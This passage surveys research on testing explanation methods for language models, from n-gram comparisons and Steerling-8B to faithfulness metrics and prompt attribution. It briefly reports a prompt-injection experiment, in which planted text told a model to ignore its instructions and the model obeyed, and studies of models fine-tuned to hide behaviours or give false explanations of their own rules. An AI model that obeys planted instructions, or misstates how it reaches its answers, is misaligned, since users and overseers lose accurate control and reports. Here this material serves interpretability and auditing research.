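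Two good predictors may agree simply because both are right, but the last figure shows that the transformer was closer to the 3-gram model than to the truth, so shared accuracy cannot explain the resemblance. However, the closest match was not fully transparent, because it used a small neural network to combine readable frequencies.

Akyürek and colleagues also found evidence inside an 8-layer transformer. Attention in two early layers went to the previous symbol. Attention in the fifth layer went to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two symbols, which is the information a 3-gram model needs. Separate small networks could also read n-gram frequencies more accurately from the transformer's internal activity than from that of other kinds of network. This is weaker evidence, because a network may contain information it never uses.

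D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what such attention could calculate. They proved that a two-layer transformer can compare the current context with every earlier position in the sequence and weight each position by how well it matches. Leaving out a smoothing term, the probability of the next token m is

P(m) = Σ_M e^β(M) N_M(m) / Σ_M e^β(M) N_M

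Here M is the set of places in the context that match, N_M is the number of earlier positions with exactly that match, and N_M(m) is the number of those positions where m came next. Each matching place adds its own amount to β(M), which multiplies the weight.

Suppose the context is two words long and each match multiplies the weight by 4. One earlier position matches both words and continues with "clean", so its weight is 16. Three others match only the latest word and continue with "small", so their combined weight is 12. The probability of "clean" is 16/28, or 0.57. If each match multiplied the weight by 100, the probability would be 0.97, and the transformer would be very nearly a plain 3-gram counter. If each match only doubled the weight, the probability would be 0.40. The strength of attention therefore controls how much influence shorter contexts have, as backoff does in an n-gram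 model. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial sequences and found the attention patterns that the proof predicted.

For these small models, there is good evidence of a shared mechanism as well as shared output. This evidence does not extend to a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions, which depend on facts from training, instructions and many other things besides repeated sequences in the prompt.

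### Matching a chatbot's answer to its training text

Post-training makes counts from the training text less reliable for predicting a chatbot's answers. For OLMo 2, a chatbot whose training data is public, post-training text makes up 1.6 billion of 4.6 trillion tokens, or about one in 2,900. The stage that taught the model to follow instructions would therefore barely change counts pooled over all the training text.

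The tool OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all of OLMo's training data, including the post-training data, for the longest passages of an answer that appear there word for word. It keeps the passages with the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how many words they share with the conversation. On 98 real conversations, this took an average of 4.5 seconds. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool highlighted those words and displayed documents that contain them.

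Such a match shows the model could have learned the wording from that document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to conclude that the document caused the answer. Establishing that would require retraining the model without the document, and even then other documents might contain the same words. OLMoTrace also makes no predictions, so it has no agreement score, unlike Nguyen's rules.

The absence of a match is equally hard to interpret, because a model can reuse a source without copying it exactly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after the researchers had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely include a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how near the top the true source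 was ranked, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share.

### Steerling-8B: making part of the model readable

Developers can build a language model that is partly transparent instead of imitating an opaque one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far to do this with named concepts, a model called Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters and comes in a basic version and a chat version.

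An ordinary language model ends with a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer calculates a score for every possible token. Steerling inserts a concept layer that rebuilds h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

The part k comes from known concepts, which are topics with a name and a description, such as "state elections". The part u comes from unknown concepts, which the model forms in training without labels, and ε is whatever remains. Each concept has a fixed direction, and the model multiplies it by an activation between 0 and 1. Because the last layer only multiplies and adds, the score for a token y splits in the same way:

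score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the token's list of output weights. Suppose the model is judging a hotel review and the token "fake" has a score of 4.0. The concept layer might show that "consumer reviews" contributed 1.5, "deception" 1.1, other known concepts 0.2, unknown concepts 0.8 and the remainder 0.4.

This sum is exact, as it is for the review classifier, but it covers only the final step, after a large, opaque transformer has calculated the activations. The list shows that "deception" raised the score by 1.1, but not how the transformer got from the words of the review to "deception". Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

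To teach the model its concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages and grouped the tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained another model to label about 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Nine people checked 100 concepts sampled from the library by looking at the words typical of each, and they reported a clearly recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses. The company relied on a language model to judge whether the trained model's own concept directions matched their names, and the chat version scored an average of 3.8 out of 5.

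### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues make Jacovi and Goldberg's general idea of a faithful explanation easier to test by defining it with two conditions. Agreement requires the explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, how changing the input or a concept will affect the output. Validity requires the change to be of a kind included in the model's training. Under this definition, faithfulness is always relative to a set of changes, so an explanation may be faithful for deleting words but not for replacing them.

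An explainer that correctly predicts the effect of deleting a word from a chatbot's input meets the first condition, but it can still fail the second because the deletion leaves a broken sentence. Steerling's training addresses this problem because it hides random tokens behind a mask symbol and has the model fill them in, which makes a sentence with a masked word a normal input. A researcher can then mask "Chicago" to see whether the verdict changes without worrying that the gap itself confused the model.

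Steerling's scores for input words are less well supported than this suggests. They come from integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from the numbers representing the mask symbol to those representing the word, and adds up the effects along the way. The model was trained on both ends of that path but not on the blends in between. None of the four interpretability measures the company tracked shows how well these scores predict the effect of actually masking a word.

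The concept layer meets the agreement condition because removing a concept's term changes the score by exactly that term. Validity required further training, because an exact formula for the output was not enough to make interventions work. When the researchers tried to steer the model late in its initial training by adding a concept's direction to its internal activity, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however large the addition. They attributed this to the absence of such additions in training, and added short training phases that included them. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised a combined score for concept presence and fluency from 1.09 to 1.19 out of 2.

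By the company's measure, concepts account for 89 per cent of the chat version's scores and the remainder for 11 per cent. The 89 per cent includes unknown concepts as well as known ones, so the share that a person can read by name is smaller. The researchers kept the remainder because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

### Cost, and what Steerling shows about other models

The concept layer adds about 4 per cent to the number of parameters. Training took 320 graphics processors about three weeks, in addition to the work of labelling the text. The basic version of Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, roughly 10 per cent lower than the 57.8 averaged by six open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The best of them, OLMo 2, scored 67.3. Guide Labs ran Steerling's tests itself and took the other models' scores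 from published reports.

The chat version, which is closer to what people use, was further behind. It averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, against 45.4 per cent for five comparable models, a relative difference of about 26 per cent. During post-training, one measure of its interpretability, the overlap between known and unknown concepts, worsened from 1.5 to 2.9, while two others improved slightly. So a property measured before post-training has to be measured again afterwards, even within one family of models.

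Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the performance lost by adding the layer did not grow with computing power over a thousandfold range. This is evidence that developers could build larger models of this kind, and it weakens the argument that capable models must be entirely opaque. All the models compared are far weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so any estimate of the loss at that level is an extrapolation.

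Steerling's explanation of an answer is not evidence of why a different chatbot gave the same answer. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave contradictory explanations, with the same feature counting toward the output in one model and against it in another. Using Steerling or any other language model as a surrogate for a chatbot would require measuring how closely its answers match the chatbot's on the questions at issue, and even a close match would show only that the two give similar answers.

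Steerling could be more useful for testing explainers. A researcher could hide its concept layer, use an explainer to identify which concepts drove a score, and compare the result with the exact sum. This would resemble the test on the review classifier, but on a model that writes whole answers. Success would again be weaker evidence than failure, because Guide Labs trained Steerling to represent concepts as separate directions that add up. An explainer that looks for such directions may not find such an orderly structure in an ordinary chatbot. A researcher could also train an ordinary large model to follow a rule the researcher already knows.

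## Testing explanation methods on large models that follow a known rule

An n-gram classifier has a known explanation but works almost nothing like a chatbot. It has no layers, and it cannot use a distant word to interpret another. A known-rule model is the same type of neural network as a chatbot, but researchers have trained or constructed it to follow a rule they know. They can write the rule into the network's weights, force the network to follow it during training, or fine-tune an existing model on examples of it. They can also leave the model unchanged and choose inputs for which they already know the relevant words.

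### Writing the rule into the network

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that converts short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose steps resemble a transformer's operations. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that a RASP program starts from the tokens and their positions, and that each step either pairs positions or maps values to other values. A program that reverses a four-token string pairs the first position with the fourth and the second with the third. Tracr turns this pairing into an attention pattern in which each position attends only to its partner. For a program that replaces every "a" with "b", Tracr writes a lookup table into the network.

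When researchers use Tracr to compile a known program into a transformer's weights, they know what every layer does and can check whether an explainer finds the right tokens and steps. But compiled models are less realistic than trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers use only hard attention, which is all or nothing, whereas an ordinary model spreads its attention over many tokens. The compiled weights are also unusually tidy. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover the program from the weights, and it reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly. An explainer might succeed on Tracr models only because of this tidiness. Researchers also cannot compile a chatbot this way, since *Tracr* says that nobody is likely ever to compile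 a full language model.

*InterpBench* (2024) describes a less artificial method, which trains a transformer on examples while forcing certain parts of it to play specific roles. Suppose a program counts the commas in a text and answers "yes" if there are more than two. The researcher runs the network on a text with three commas and on another with one, then copies the activity of the part assigned to the count from the first run into the second. The second run's answer should change from "no" to "yes". Copying the activity of a part with no assigned role should not change the answer. Researchers trained each of the 86 InterpBench models until it passed all such checks on held-out inputs.

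Training gives these networks more natural weights than Tracr's, and the swaps provide evidence of the mechanism as well as the output. But 85 of the 86 models carry out small programs. The remaining one has six layers and represents each token with 64 numbers, where a chatbot uses thousands. It follows a simplified version of a mechanism that researchers had proposed for how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chooses the right name to complete a sentence.

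### Letting grammar supply the answer

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". A researcher can therefore apply an explanation method to an ordinary language model's preference for "are" over "is", and check whether the method ranks "keys" as the most important word. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran this test on about 29,000 samples of real text, using a grammar parser to find each verb's subject.

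They compared five explainers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among each layer's inputs in turn, in proportion to their contributions. AttnLRP also assigns part of the score to the calculation of the attention weights, which LRP treats as fixed. ALTI-Logit divides the score by a different route through the attention layers. The two gradient methods measure how much a tiny change in each token affects the score, and one of them multiplies this by the numbers that represent the token. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject, which is 1 if the subject always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

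| Explainer | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Gradient | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The best explanation method was different for each model. The plain gradient was the best on BERT but barely better than chance on Llama, even though the task and sentences were the same. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences. An explanation method's success on one transformer is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even before considering chatbots.

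The study also shows how much errors in the answer key can affect scores. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with that key and 0.81 with the corrected one. The corrected key still contains some errors because the parser makes mistakes. Grammar also determines only which word ought to matter. A model could choose the right verb form from another clue in the sentence, and an explanation method that accurately reported that clue would score lower.

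### Passages that contradict what the model remembers

Chatbots often answer from documents, and users want to know whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses cases in which the source can be identified from the answer. For example, a model answers "Newport" when asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The researchers then add a false passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a highlight explanation should show this. Other cases used an irrelevant passage, two conflicting passages, or one irrelevant and one conflicting passage.

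The researchers ran four explainers on five open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures the change in the answer's score. Integrated gradients is the method Steerling uses for input words. A third explainer shows the attention weights of one influential attention head, a unit that directs attention within a layer. The fourth, MechLight, searches all layers for the head that most favours the given answer over its rival, and shows that head's attention.

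With one conflicting passage, the five highest scores from feature ablation typically removed about 20 per cent of the uncertainty over whether the model had used the passage. MechLight removed about 17 per cent, and the other two methods about 9 per cent. With two passages, MechLight removed the most, about 25 per cent. However, MechLight had an advantage because it was given the competing answers beforehand and chose its attention head according to which one the model gave. It needs those answers to work, and a chatbot's user seldom has them.

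When the model copied its answer from the passage, integrated gradients usually ranked the copied word near the top. But it ranked the passage's words about as high when the model had ignored the passage and answered from memory, so a user who saw "Ankara" highlighted would learn little about whether the model had relied on it.

Every explainer became less accurate as passages grew longer. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias. This is a serious limitation for explaining chatbots, whose inputs are often long. Sun and colleagues did not test models trained to follow instructions, and their method provides no known answer to check explanations against when the passage agrees with the model's memory, which is more common.

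### Asking a model to state the rule it follows

Researchers can also use known rules to test a model's explanations of its own behavior. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces a dataset called ArticulateRules, with 29 types of rule for sorting short strings of words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". A model first labels strings as true or false, then states the rule in its own words. The dataset includes 15 kinds of altered string, such as one with "parisian" in place of "paris", to check whether the model follows the intended rule or a similar one.

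When the prompt contained labelled examples, GPT-3 produced a correct statement of the rule 7 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 72 per cent of the time. Each figure covers the three rules that the model applied best. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it applied ten rules with more than 90 per cent accuracy on both ordinary and altered strings, but it did not produce a correct statement of any of them. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, its explanations still scored zero on seven of the ten rules and above 15 per cent on only one.

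These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The GPT-3 result still shows that a model can reliably follow a simple rule without being able to state it. GPT-4's success is harder to interpret because the labelled examples were in its prompt. It could have worked out the rule from them, as any reader could, without any access to how it produced its own labels.

Even with the fine-tuned GPT-3, the researchers did not fully know what rule the model followed. They left one kind of alteration out of the training and then tested the model on it. Accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on all ten rules when they left out one kind, on six rules when they left out another, and on three when they left out a third. Researchers can know that a fine-tuned model follows a rule only on the kinds of input they have tested.

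### Reporting numerical preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed a test that a model could not pass by reading examples in its prompt. They invented decisions for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and described each option by five attributes. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The character always chose the option with the higher total

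Σ ωᵢoᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are −40 for ceiling height and +80 for natural light, and the other attributes are equal. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.3 scores −12, and one with values of 0.2 and 0.6 scores 40, so Macbeth takes the second. This is the same kind of weighted sum as the review classifier's, now inside a large model.

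The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights. They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the match was imperfect, it was fairer to compare the models' reports with the learned weights than with the intended ones.

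In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighed each attribute, and their reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Before the models learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a condo cannot explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, and one of 0.74 means about 55 per cent. The reports contain information about the model's choices, but a single reported weight could easily mislead a user who relied on it.

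Plunkett and colleagues did not claim that the models had introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the main alternative: fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" alongside the habit of choosing low ones, and the model may simply recall the fact. If the preferences stay fixed, the report is equally accurate either way. But if a new system prompt changed how the model chose, a stored fact could become outdated and nothing in the report would show it.

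A replication in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate choices and accurate reports can develop at different times. Without training in self-report, only a model with 32 billion parameters showed signs of reporting random preferences accurately. Between two stages of its fine-tuning, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences rose modestly to 0.92, while the accuracy of its reports rose sharply to 0.83. When the researchers disabled parts of the network at both stages, the effects began five or six layers earlier in the version that reported accurately. Information about the preferences may therefore have to reach the right layers before the model can report it. Two versions of a chatbot could behave almost identically but differ greatly in how well they explain themselves.

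Researchers who test tools for examining a model's internal activity must also check whether they could have learned the rule by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 models to follow hidden decision trees, for example about whether to buy a car. They trained some to explain the true rule, some to explain a false one and some to give no explanation. Another AI system then predicted a model's new decisions after seeing ten others, with or without the output of an explanation tool. When the model's own explanation was true, asking for it worked at least as well as any tool that examined internal activity. When the explanation was false or missing, gradient-based attribution methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but several popular tools gave no reliable benefit. A tool that seems to work on a truthful model may therefore add nothing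 to the model's own explanation.

### Testing the tests of faithfulness

When no rule is known, researchers rely on faithfulness metrics such as the deletion test. Integrated gradients and attention weights had scored well on such tests before Sun and colleagues found them nearly useless for identifying the source of an answer. Feature ablation did better in their study and usually scores well on the tests too, so the tests have some value, but a method that scores well may still be unreliable.

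Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked metrics for explanations in words. They edited two copies of a model so that one treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is true of the first copy and false of the second, although it fits the answer of both. A good metric, applied to the first copy, should give this explanation a higher score than "Rihanna is a lawyer". Over N such pairs, the metric's own score is

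D = (1/N) Σ 1[F(true explanation) > F(false explanation)]

where F is the faithfulness score and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing would give 0.50.

The study tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and no metric beat guessing on every task with both models. The most consistent was paraphrasing, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is reworded. It was significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons, but never scored above 0.61. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots and measures how much the answer shifts. On the fact-checking task, it scored 0.82 with Qwen and 0.28 with Gemma, so someone who validated it on Qwen and then trusted it on Gemma would have been badly misled.

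Two metrics scored close to zero, mostly because the formula counts a tie as a failure. These metrics give coarse results, such as faithful or unfaithful, and often give both explanations the same result. A metric that always tied would score 0, but breaking the ties by coin toss would raise its score to about 0.50. The low scores therefore mostly reflect a failure to distinguish between the explanations, not a pattern of rating false explanations higher. When the researchers compared yes-or-no and graded versions of four metrics on Qwen, the graded version did better every time.

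The known answers were also more reliable on some tasks than on others. If an edit has worked, the model should usually assign a higher probability to the true explanation than to the false one. It did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but for fewer than half the pairs in a task about analogies between capital cities. The analogy results are therefore weak evidence about the metrics, because the supposedly true explanation may not have been true of the model. The fact-checking results are more reliable, and the two metrics that beat chance on both models scored only between 0.54 and 0.60 on that task. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made most of the edits by adding the false fact to the prompt, so the metrics could perform differently on explanations that a chatbot produces unaided.

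### Are planted rules too easy to find?

A planted rule may be simpler than anything a model learns in ordinary training, and easier to separate from the rest of the model's behaviour. If so, tests on known-rule models will overstate how well explanation methods work. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this worry with evidence from 33 fine-tuned models. The researchers ran each model on text unrelated to the planted behaviour, before and after fine-tuning, and the difference in its internal activity still revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. They concluded that these signals were artificially strong and advised mixing unrelated data into the training.

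The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models, and found that investigators had more success with models trained on documents about the behaviour than with models trained on demonstrations of it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often in nearly all the models trained to have it, but the success of four tools for reading internal activity still varied greatly between models with the same quirk. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal post-training data, which is closer to how a deployed chatbot would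 acquire one. The same tool can therefore pass or fail on the same behaviour in the same base model, depending on how the behaviour was trained.

The best reply is that researchers can measure this artificiality and reduce it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their conversational quality had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. They retrained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of single target answers, which recovered much of the loss. They also recommend blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

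W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW_t

Here W₀ is the original model, W_t is the fine-tuned one, and q sets how much of the planted behaviour to keep. Contrary to the earlier advice, the researchers warn against routinely mixing in ordinary chat data, because this sometimes damaged the models further.

Their results also complicate the objection. One of the tools they tested, the logit lens, translates a network's intermediate activity into likely words. Across 19 of the models with planted quirks, it worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Planting a rule carelessly can therefore make it harder to find as well as easier. This makes a failure on an easy case less decisive than is usually assumed. Before rejecting an explainer that fails on a known-rule model, a researcher should check that the model can still hold a normal conversation.

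Researchers can also test explanations against known answers that they didn't train into the model, as the grammar test does. In a final experiment, Plunkett and colleagues used 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never been taught. The models had to rely on their existing ideas about each character, such as which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would choose. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, and training on the planted preferences raised this to 0.71 and 0.70. Common sense could have helped here, because it may shape both the choices and the reports. The planted preferences had ruled this out by using random weights. The similar improvement on both kinds of preference is better evidence than either result alone, because the planted preferences guard against lucky guessing and the natural ones are less artificially simple.

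## Attributing a chatbot's written answer to parts of its prompt

LIME and SHAP can only explain a number, such as a model's score. For the review classifier, that score was the log-odds of "fake", and in most of the tests on larger models it was the score of one word, such as "are" or "Ankara". A chatbot that writes a paragraph gives no single score, so the person who wants an explanation has to choose one, and that choice determines what the explanation is about.

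### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose a user pastes in this invented review and asks whether it is genuine: "We stayed at this luxury hotel in Chicago. Everything was perfect and the staff were amazing. We will be back in the spring." The chatbot answers, "Probably fake. The review of this luxury hotel is all praise and no detail." An explainer then deletes one sentence of the review at a time.

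One way to measure the effect is to ask how probable the original answer would have been without the deleted sentence. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average this over the answer's tokens:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered prompt, y is the original answer and ℓ is its length in tokens. The explainer feeds the model the original answer and reads off the probability of each token, so the model generates no new text.

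The chatbot can also write a new answer to the altered prompt. The explainer can measure how similar in meaning the two answers are, usually by converting each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Or a person or another model can judge one property of the new answer, such as whether it still calls the review fake. The table applies all three methods to the same prompt, with invented figures.

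| Deleted sentence | New answer | Fall in average log-probability of old answer | Fall in similarity | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We stayed at this luxury hotel…" | "Probably fake. The review is all praise and no detail." | 0.43 | 0.06 | no |
| "Everything was perfect…" | "Probably genuine. The review of this luxury hotel is short and plain." | 0.11 | 0.15 | yes |
| "We will be back…" | The old answer, plus "Real guests usually mention the room, the price or a complaint." | 0.01 | 0.22 | no |

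Each score ranks a different sentence first. Without the first sentence, the model is unlikely to write "luxury". If the probability of that word falls from 0.5 to 0.0005, its logarithm falls by 6.9, or 0.43 per token over the answer's 16 tokens. Deleting the second sentence reverses the verdict, but it lowers the probability of "fake" only from 0.9 to 0.3 and that of "praise" from 0.4 to 0.2, so the log probability falls by just 0.11 per token. The third sentence ranks first on similarity because the chatbot happens to add some advice when that sentence is missing. A user who wants to know why the chatbot said "fake" needs the score in the last column.

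The scores also produce different rankings on real text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared rankings from six scores on summaries and on answers to questions about a passage. The log-probability rankings clearly differed from those of the five scores that use only the model's text. Two of those five had an average rank correlation of 0.75 on one task and 0.83 on the other, so agreement between two scores has to be measured again for each new model and task.

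The researchers recommend using log-probabilities when they are available, because the resulting rankings held up well on all three scores used to check them. The best substitute was BERTScore, which matches words in two texts by meaning. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more people thought BERTScore highlights explained the summary better than log-probability highlights did. The researchers took this as a sign that having access only to the text may sometimes not make explanations worse. The survey supports this only weakly, because it measured how faithful the highlights looked, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against asking people to judge that.

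Log-probabilities also require an API that can score a given answer, even one the model might no longer give once the prompt changes. An API that reports probabilities only for the tokens the model has just written is not enough. For models that reason before answering, the probability of the visible answer also depends on the reasoning, which would change with the prompt. Scoring the old answer after the old reasoning would miss every effect that the prompt has on the answer by changing the reasoning. For many current chatbots, the text-based scores and judged properties are therefore the practical options.

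### Explaining one statement

An explainer can also score part of the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the user select a statement and measures the probability of its tokens given the prompt and everything the model wrote before them. If the user selects only "fake", deleting the second sentence lowers the word's log-probability by log(0.9/0.3), or 1.1, and the other deletions barely change it. The user's question can now be answered from the ranking, without a judge.

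This calculation holds the earlier part of the answer fixed. If the user selects "all praise and no detail" instead, the model's input includes the verdict "Probably fake" in every trial. The scores therefore omit any influence the review had on the stated reason through the verdict.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the attribution depends on which text counts as input. A model has written "Le chien est" and the next word is "noir", French for "black". If the French words count as inputs, integrated gradients gives them most of the credit, since they help to predict the next word. If the method holds them fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct for their choice of inputs, but a user who sees only the highlights cannot tell which choice produced them.

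A chatbot's citations point to sources that support a statement, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues look for the sources that caused the chatbot to write it. If a chatbot misreads a sentence about Chicago and makes a false claim, a causal method should find the misread sentence, but a good citation system should find nothing because nothing in the prompt supports the claim.

### How ContextCite works

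ContextCite splits the documents in a prompt into sentences. It then deletes each sentence with probability 1/2 and records the probability p that the chatbot assigns to its original statement. After repeating this, it fits a linear regression that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences are present, and uses each sentence's weight as its score.

This is close to LIME, but ContextCite uses a penalty called LASSO, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The penalty suits the task because only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement. It also reduces the computation needed. In one example, ContextCite scored 98 sentences with 32 deletions, too few for an ordinary regression to determine 98 weights.

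Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. In the first test, they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the statement's log-probability fell. In the second, they deleted random sets of sentences, added up the scores of the remaining ones, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat every alternative, including attention weights and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, another case of a method that worked well on one transformer but not on another.

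Both tests use the score that the method was fitted to. They show that ContextCite predicts how deletions affect the probability of the statement, but not that this probability captures what the user wanted to know. The tests are also hard to interpret when the model could have given the answer without the relevant passage. Deleting the passage may then hardly lower the probability, even if the answer did come from it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) examines this case.

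An experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence because the correct attribution is known. The researchers planted text in the documents telling the model to ignore its instructions and do something else, so when the model obeyed, the planted text had to be the cause. ContextCite ranked that text first more than 95 per cent of the time. This is an easy case, with one strong cause and many irrelevant sentences, but unlike most of the known-rule tests, it involves written answers from models that follow instructions.

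### Words, sentences and documents

The size of the prompt units being scored determines what an explanation can show and how much computation it takes. Scoring whole documents takes little computation and leaves each document intact, but a user then has to search the highest-scoring document for the relevant line. Scoring words is more precise, but it takes more computation, and deleting single words breaks sentences.

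MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores large units of the prompt first and then splits the important ones. Suppose a prompt has 40 sentences of 20 words each. The researchers suggest about ten altered prompts per unit, so scoring all 800 words directly would take about 8,000 calls to the model, while scoring the sentences would take about 400. If the user then splits the top two sentences into words and leaves the other 38 whole, there are 78 units to score, which takes about 780 more calls, for a total of about 1,180. The method can miss a crucial word if its sentence did not score highly as a whole.

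MExGen can use different scoring methods. One of them, C-LIME, is a form of LIME that removes only a few units at a time, so that the altered prompts stay close to the original. The researchers removed the top-ranked words first and measured the area under the curve of the drop in output score, up to the first 20 per cent of tokens. A higher score means a faster fall. On news summaries from a small model, C-LIME scored 14.7, removing one unit at a time scored 14.1, and the SHAP library's standard method for text scored 10.7. On questions about short paragraphs, the scores were 61.2, 59.9 and 59.4 respectively. C-LIME scored highest in both cases, but removing one unit at a time, a much simpler method, scored nearly as high. In the survey, people showed no significant preference between sentence-level highlights and mixed ones.

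### Parts that work only together

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Suppose the model's score is +2 with both "never" and "fails", −2 with only "fails", −1 with only "never" and 0 with neither. The Shapley values are then +1.5 for "never" and +0.5 for "fails". They correctly add up to +2, but a reader would expect the score to fall to +0.5 without "never", and it actually falls to −2.

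A list can avoid this by including an entry for the pair, with −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and +5 for the two together. The 2-gram "great location" solves the same problem in the review classifier. In a long prompt, however, the parts that work together may not be adjacent, and a ranked list of n-grams can't include an entry for parts that are separated. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three that SPEX found was the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

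There are too many groups to try them all. One hundred units form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few groups matter. It chooses which units to mask using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. It then decodes the pattern of outputs to identify the groups that matter. For 100 units and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 calls to the model.

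Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this roughly tenfold. They found that when a group of units matters, most of the smaller groups made by leaving out one member also matter. Decision trees built one after another, as in XGBoost, are good at finding such patterns. ProxySPEX therefore masks random sets of units, records the model's output, fits the trees as a surrogate for that one prompt, and converts them into a list of groups. About 200 groups were enough to retain the surrogate's accuracy.

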